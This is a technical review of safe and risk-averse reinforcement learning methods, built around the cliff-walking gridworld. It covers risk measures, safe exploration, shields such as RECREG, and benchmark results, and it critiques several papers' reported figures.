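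In an example with β = 0.5, one action has a value of 0.4 and an indicator of 0.62, while another has a value of 0.3 and an indicator of 0.37. Ordinary SARSA ranks the first action higher, but the adjusted ranking puts the second one ahead. The indicator does not depend on the direction of the change, so an action whose value is rising can receive the same deduction as one whose value is falling.

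Their cliff grid gives −1 per move, +101 at the goal and −49 for a fall. It also has a region of traps that force the agent downward into the cliff. The next table gives the average return over the last 20 episodes, with the average number of failures in brackets.

| Grid | SARSA | Q-learning | Risk-averse SARSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 7, low uncertainty | 72.5 (72.7) | 74.6 (61.5) | 88.0 (21.7) |
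| 10 × 7, high uncertainty | 69.8 (196.9) | 84.3 (77.6) | 89.5 (30.1) |
| 30 × 21, high uncertainty | −177.1 (523.6) | 42.1 (362.7) | 55.6 (196.5) |

On the first grid, these counts mean 70% fewer failures than SARSA and 65% fewer than Q-learning. The paper's text gives reductions of 35% and 30%, which don't match its table.

The improvement is large, but it probably comes more from better exploration than from an aversion to risky outcomes. Shahrooei and Baheri describe traps that always work the same way, so the outcome has no randomness for a risk measure to penalize. The indicator instead discourages actions whose estimates are still changing. Shahrooei and Baheri also state a theorem that a large enough β reduces visits to risky states, but the proof relies on an informal argument that dangerous actions build up larger indicators.

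The method helped less when the agent couldn't fully see its surroundings. In a simulated rover task with high uncertainty, it reduced collisions by only about 1% and had a lower average return than the standard version.

### Convergence without discounting

Most convergence proofs for these rules need a discount factor below 1, but the textbook cliff has none. Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, prove convergence without discounting for two other measures. The first is the entropic risk measure,

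−(1/λ) log E[ e^(−λ × return) ],

where E denotes an average over all possible returns. A small λ gives nearly the ordinary mean, and a larger one gives exponentially more weight to large losses. The shortcut's value is −10.4 at λ = 0.001 but −1,313 at λ = 0.01.

Without discounting, this measure can be minus infinity even when the average return is finite. On the slippery textbook grid with σ = 0.1, for example, each attempt at the edge route has about a 24% chance of ending in a fall, which lowers the return by roughly 107 points, including the wasted steps. Each additional fall makes an outcome about a quarter as likely but multiplies its weight by e^(107λ). Once λ exceeds about 0.013, the weights grow faster than the probabilities shrink, and the sum is infinite.

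Su and colleagues prove that their version of Q-learning converges under the usual conditions on exploration and step sizes, provided that every policy eventually reaches an end state and the temporal-difference errors stay within fixed bounds. These bounds rule out the infinite values. Their proof combines the bounds with the fact that raising the values of later states never lowers the values of earlier ones. The usual proof instead relies on discounting to bring any two sets of estimates closer together at each update.

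The second measure, entropic value at risk (EVaR), is always finite and closely approximates CVaR. The algorithm solves the entropic problem for several values of λ and selects the best result, which is optimal to within a chosen error.

They tested it on a cliff grid where moves went astray 9% of the time. At an EVaR level of 0.2, the estimate matched an exact calculation after about 20,000 samples. The results for two learned policies are harder to explain. The policy for level 0.2 had an average return of 1.92 and no returns below zero, while the less cautious policy for level 0.6 averaged −0.074. EVaR can never exceed the mean, so the first policy would also have been better at level 0.6, and the second can't have been optimal unless the allowed error was large.

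### The samples are still missing

The main objection to all these rules is that an agent has to experience bad outcomes before it can give them more weight. After 500 crossings of the original shortcut, 61% of agents have had no failures. For these agents, the worst case, the expectile and CVaR are all −4, and the estimated probability of an error is zero, so they would all rate the shortcut above the detour.

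CVaR also makes the first failure shift the estimate more. With φ = 5% and v = −4, a clean crossing gives a target of −4, but a failure gives −4 − 2,000/0.05 = −40,004. The average is the correct −44, but the targets' variance is 400 times that of ordinary returns. This agrees with Luo and Delage's proof, in which the bound on the noise grows as 1/φ². Estimating the 40-point contribution from failures to within 10% would take about 384,000 crossings, as many as estimating the failure probability itself that accurately.

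Luo and Delage partly address the rarity of failures by storing past moves and reusing them. This makes better use of each failure and helps the agent avoid forgetting it, but if 500 stored crossings include no failures, the agent can't learn about failures by replaying them. Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm can learn from simulated episodes, so a designer who knew the true failure probability could use importance sampling to simulate failures more often.

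The slippery-grid experiments don't test the objection, because their hazards are common. Moves went astray 21% of the time in Geibel and Wysotzki's grid and 9% of the time in Su and colleagues' grid, and the slides in Luo and Delage's grid had probabilities of 10% and 20%. Luo and Delage found that their neural-network agents performed worse when the risk level was set too low, even with frequent noise. They suggest that the agents were still uncertain about the environment and that strong risk aversion may have made them explore less.

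## Keeping the learner off the edge during training

With all the learning rules so far, the agent has to fail before it can learn to avoid failing. If even a few failures are unacceptable, the designer can restrict which actions the agent can try.

On the textbook cliff grid, only 11 moves lead into the cliff: "right" from the start, and "down" from each of the ten cells above the cliff. If the program blocks these moves and the agent draws its random moves from the rest, Q-learning finds the 13-step edge route without falling. With ε = 0.1, the agent averages about −15 per episode while it explores, compared with −49 for an unprotected agent on the same route. The size of the penalty no longer matters, because the agent never receives it. SARSA learns the edge route too, since random moves there can no longer cause a fall.

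The update rule must also leave out blocked actions when Q-learning looks for the best next action. If the table starts at zero, the entries for these actions stay at zero, which is higher than any value the agent has learned. If they were included, Q-learning would value every cell on the edge at 0. The target for going right from X would then be −1 instead of −7, and the target for going left would also be −1.

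The zeros also matter if someone removes the block after training. At the start, the greedy agent would choose "right", valued at 0, over "up", valued at −13, and walk off the cliff on its first move.

Knowing which moves to block requires a model of the grid, a set of states and actions already known to be safe, or a supervisor who can stop the agent in time.

### Exploring where a return is possible

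In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) define safety by whether the agent can return from the states it reaches. They point out that the usual guarantees for exploration assume ergodicity, meaning that the agent can eventually reach any state from any other. This assumption fails for most physical systems, which would break before they had explored much. Their algorithm considers only policies it can guarantee are safe in this sense, and favors those that explore more. It may miss the best policy because it searches only some of the safe ones.

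Returnability protects an agent from irreversible mistakes, but the agent can still make mistakes that incur large penalties. On the textbook cliff, this criterion would allow the agent to fall, because a fall sends it back to the start, and from there it can reach every other cell. The criterion would rule out falls only if they ended the episode, and the goal would then need an exception because it ends the episode too.

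*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) requires both that a state is safe and that the agent can return from it. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts unmeasured values from nearby measurements. In a simulation of a 120 by 70 meter area of Mars, the method explored over 80% of the terrain that a rover could safely reach and stayed out of a crater. A version that didn't check whether the rover could return soon got stuck where it had no safe path to its next target.

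This works if nearby measurements give some warning of danger, as a steepening slope does. The textbook cliff gives none, because ordinary moves have a reward of −1 right up to the edge. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) instead relies on known similarities between moves. An agent that knew the ten "down" moves off the cliff were alike could rule them all out together.

### Scoring safety separately from reward

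Island Navigation, a grid from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, gives the agent its distance to the water as a warning, so the agent could refuse any move that would reduce that distance to zero. Leike and colleagues kept this signal separate from the reward, which made the task an early benchmark for measuring both an agent's safety during learning and the reward it earns.

Later benchmarks have extended the idea. In Safety Gym (2019), simulated robots must reach goals while avoiding hazards. MASA-Safe-RL (2025) includes gridworlds with rules that cover several steps. Under one rule, an agent that enters a certain kind of cell must reach another kind within ten steps. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) tested their method on both benchmarks.

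### Shields

A shield is a program that checks each action the agent proposes and replaces any that could break a formal rule. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). The designer supplies the rule, such as "never enter a cliff cell", and a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action. An algorithm uses these to find the states from which the agent can obey the rule forever, and the shield blocks any action that could take the agent out of those states.

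On firm ground, this blocks the same 11 moves as before. When the ground is slippery, a run of slips can take the agent over the edge from any cell, so the algorithm marks every row as unsafe and leaves the shield with no safe actions.

Probabilistic shields avoid this by allowing a small risk. With a slip probability of 0.01, an agent on the edge route has about a 2.7% chance of falling at least once, compared with about 0.26% on the middle route. A limit of 1% per episode would rule out the edge route but allow the middle one.

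### Learning only from safe data

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, collect training data with a policy that stays inside a known safe set. This policy doesn't have to be good at the task, but it must be random enough to explore. A designer can write it by hand, copy an existing controller or train it on safe records. The learner then uses the target

r + γλ log Σ_b π(b|s′) e^(Q(s′,b)/λ),

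where π is the data-collecting policy, mixed with a little uniform randomness, and λ controls how closely the learner keeps to it. This is G-learning's target with λ = 1/β and a safe policy in place of the uniform prior.

Suppose λ = 1 and the safe policy picks evenly among the three safe moves in Y. Without the extra randomness, the target is −7.86 for going right from X and −9.57 for going up, so the agent stays on the edge. Neither target includes the penalty.

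On this grid, the extra randomness can make the target for going right from X too high. If it makes up 1% of π and the entry for the untried action "down" is still zero, the target rises to −6.64, above the best policy's true value of −7. Starting the table with low values would fix this.

The researchers' own grid test avoided this problem because it used FrozenLake, a 4 × 4 grid where reaching the goal gives 1 point and falling into a hole has no penalty. The hand-written policy that collected the training data gave zero probability to moves into holes, so training involved no violations. Over five runs, the method learned faster and more consistently than standard Q-learning trained with the same policy, and both ended up outperforming that policy. But the policy also favored moves along the best paths, so it already contained part of the solution.

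Lim and colleagues also tested the method on balancing a pole on a cart, where they counted an episode as unsafe if the pole tilted more than 9°. At most levels of return, the method had a smaller share of unsafe episodes than the other methods. In the hardest version, with continuous actions and only stored data, it became too cautious and performed poorly. The researchers attribute this to an inaccurate estimate of the safe policy.

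### One table for the task and another for safety

RECREG keeps separate tables for the task and for safety. The task table holds ordinary action values. RECREG uses the safety table to learn a backup policy that minimizes the chance of ever breaking the rule. Before each move, the shield estimates the chance of a violation if the agent took the proposed action and the backup policy then took over. If the risk is too high, the backup policy chooses the move instead.

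The method has three versions:

- The exact version knows all the transition probabilities and can limit the risk from the first step.
- The model-based version estimates these probabilities from experience.
- The model-free version learns the risk directly.

When the shield rejects an action, RECREG records a value of zero for it in the task table. The proofs assume that no reward is negative, in which case the zero discourages the agent from proposing the action again. On the textbook cliff, where rewards are negative, zero would make the rejected action look best, so a designer would need to record a low number instead.

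Goodall and Belardinelli tested RECREG on two 20 × 20 grids with lava, where the agent had a 4% chance of slipping on each move. Reaching the goal gave 1 point, and the task reward had no penalty for lava. They report the share of safe episodes among the last 100 in training, averaged over ten runs. The next table converts this to unsafe episodes per 100, for which the limit was 5 on the first grid and 1 on the second.

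| Method | First grid: return | First grid: unsafe | Second grid: return | Second grid: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.303 | 63 | 0.986 | 1.4 |
| Q-learning with a penalty | 0.998 | 0.2 | 0.414 | 1.5 |
| RECREG, model-free | 0.998 | 0.2 | 0.665 | 0.5 |
| RECREG, model-based | 0.997 | 0.2 | 0.681 | 1.5 |

On the first grid, a penalty worked as well as a shield. On the second, only the model-free shield met the limit, and its average return was about a third lower than ordinary Q-learning's. That return had a standard error of 0.27, so some runs probably reached the goal almost every time while others rarely did. These results leave out violations early in training, when a learned shield is least reliable.

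The researchers say RECREG met the safety limit in almost all cases across the nine tabular tests, but this depends on which limit applies. For three of the tests, the paper gives the limit as 99% safe episodes in one place and 97.5% in another. The model-free version missed the limit in four of the nine tests if those three are held to 99%, but in only one if they are held to 97.5%. That one was a small Pacman game, where 89% of episodes were safe instead of the required 99%.

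### Penalties compared with shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) compares penalties and shields more directly. The agent moves through a simulated city to a goal worth 1 point. In half the episodes, pedestrians block the shortest route. The large map also has a military zone that the agent must never enter. On the smaller, stochastic map, the agent has a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move instead of making the one it chose. Breaking a rule ends the episode.

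The agent chooses among options, which are actions that last several steps. Each option takes it to the next intersection in one direction. The shield multiplies the probability of choosing each option by the estimated chance of completing it safely, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A shield that checks only one step ahead can miss risks that build up over several steps. For example, on the edge of the slippery cliff with σ = 0.01, each move to the right is 99.75% safe, but an option that crosses all ten cells is only about 97.5% safe.

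A table or neural network estimates how safe each option is, learning from a simpler rule that checks whether the next cell is dangerous. The agents either started with this estimate already trained or learned it during the task. They used PPO instead of Q-learning and trained for 500,000 steps.

The researchers also tried six penalties without a shield, with five runs each. The table gives the final return and the total number of violations during training.

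| Penalty | Large map: return | Large map: violations | Stochastic map: return | Stochastic map: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 139.9 | 0.716 | 112.0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 144.4 | 0.693 | 110.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 146.9 | 0.681 | 110.0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 139.4 | 0.704 | 104.3 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 146.7 | 0.702 | 94.1 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 144.5 | 0.679 | 98.6 |

On the stochastic map, increasing the penalty from 0.1 to 0.9 reduced violations by only 16%. Compared with the penalty method, the shield reduced violations by 79%, to roughly 20, when the agent learned the safety estimates during the task, and by 99%, to roughly 1, when it had those estimates from the start. All the methods reached nearly the best possible return.

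On the large map, even the smallest penalty left the agent with a return of zero. Without a penalty, the same agent solved the task but had roughly 1,000 violations. The penalized agent likely failed because it learned to avoid risky streets before it had found the goal often enough to learn that the trip was worthwhile. The shielded agent that learned its safety estimates during the task had about 130 violations, nearly as many as the penalized agents, but it reached the goal. A method that adjusted its penalty during training also solved the task, with about 770 violations.

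The comparison favors the shield because the researchers gave it perfect sensors and a correct rule for recognizing danger, while the penalized agents had to learn what was dangerous. The near-zero counts for the pretrained version probably also leave out any violations that occurred while the researchers gathered data for it.

### Steering exploration away from danger

An agent can also explore dangerous actions less often without blocking them. Law (2005), in *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, gives each action a risk score that rises with the unpredictability of its outcome and falls with its expected immediate reward. The agent then ranks actions by

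w × (1 − risk) + (1 − w) × Q(s,a),

where w sets how much weight it gives to safety. It uses this number in place of the action value in Boltzmann exploration.

Other kinds of directed exploration can increase the danger. An agent that seeks out places it has rarely visited will head for a distant cliff, even when it has a clear path to the goal.

Law tested the method on two 20 × 20 slippery cliff grids, over 100 episodes and 20 runs. With w = 0.6 and a correct model of the grid, agents fell less often during training and earned more than with ordinary Boltzmann exploration. The method also did better than two other methods that favored states visited rarely or less recently. When SARSA agents learned the model themselves on the grid with the nearer cliff, they took about twice as many episodes to reach the same training score, and the method lost its advantage.

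Considering only safety (w = 1) worked badly. The agents wandered for about 40,000 steps per episode, and about 70% of training episodes still ended in a fall, because on slippery ground an agent that never reaches the goal eventually slips off the edge.

Making an agent averse to uncertainty doesn't necessarily prevent falls. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) compared agents with different attitudes to their own uncertainty about how a gridworld worked. The risk-averse agents fell about as often as the risk-neutral ones.

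### A learned shield also needs failures

Lim and colleagues object that methods that learn to estimate risk must still experience unsafe transitions. On the textbook cliff, RECREG's model-free version would start with no evidence against any of the 11 dangerous moves, so the agent could try each one once.

A shielded agent may need to try each move off the cliff only once. With a step size of 0.1, one fall raises the estimated risk of that move from 0 to 0.1, which is enough for a shield with a 1% risk limit to block it. An unprotected Q-learning agent also needs at least 11 falls to learn the edge route, but at ε = 0.1 it then keeps falling about once every three episodes.

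This reply is much weaker for the shortcut that fails once in a thousand crossings. Until the first failure, a learned shield would estimate the risk at zero. That failure would raise the estimate to 10%, a hundred times the true value. With a limit of 1%, the shield would block the shortcut, even though its true risk is well below that. This is the hot stove effect again, but now the agent cannot recover, because the shield never lets it try the shortcut again.

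RECREG's proofs have a related problem, because they assume that the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair, including those the shield is supposed to prevent. The model-based version also has a guarantee that holds after a finite number of visits, but with the settings for the first lava grid, the proof requires nearly 40 billion visits to every pair. This is a worst-case bound, but the guarantee still doesn't explain the good results in much shorter runs.

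Prior knowledge can reduce the number of real failures. A designer can train the shield in a simulator or, as Ascari and colleagues did, give it a simple rule for recognizing immediate danger. Their rule identifies a dangerous cell before the agent enters it, so in principle the agent could stop in time and still record the option as unsafe.

### When a shield blocks the best route

A shield can also be too strict. Suppose the slippery cliff has σ = 0.01 and the designer allows a 5% chance of falling in a 100-step episode. The edge route is acceptable because its total risk is 2.7%. But if RECREG divides the 5% evenly across the steps, each step is allowed only 0.05%. Moving into the row above the cliff carries a risk of about 0.25%, even if the backup policy immediately moves the agent away, so the shield would block the edge route.

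Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that an even split is usually too conservative. Their alternative is to start with the whole allowance and subtract only each step's immediate risk. The edge route would then use about 2.75 of the 5 percentage points, so the shield would allow it.

In larger tests, the loss of reward with RECREG depended on the task. On one Safety Gym task, RECREG reduced the violation rate by 91% and the return by 22% compared with the same agent without a shield. In the Atari game Seaquest, where the rule was that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, it reduced the violation rate by 86% without lowering the average return.
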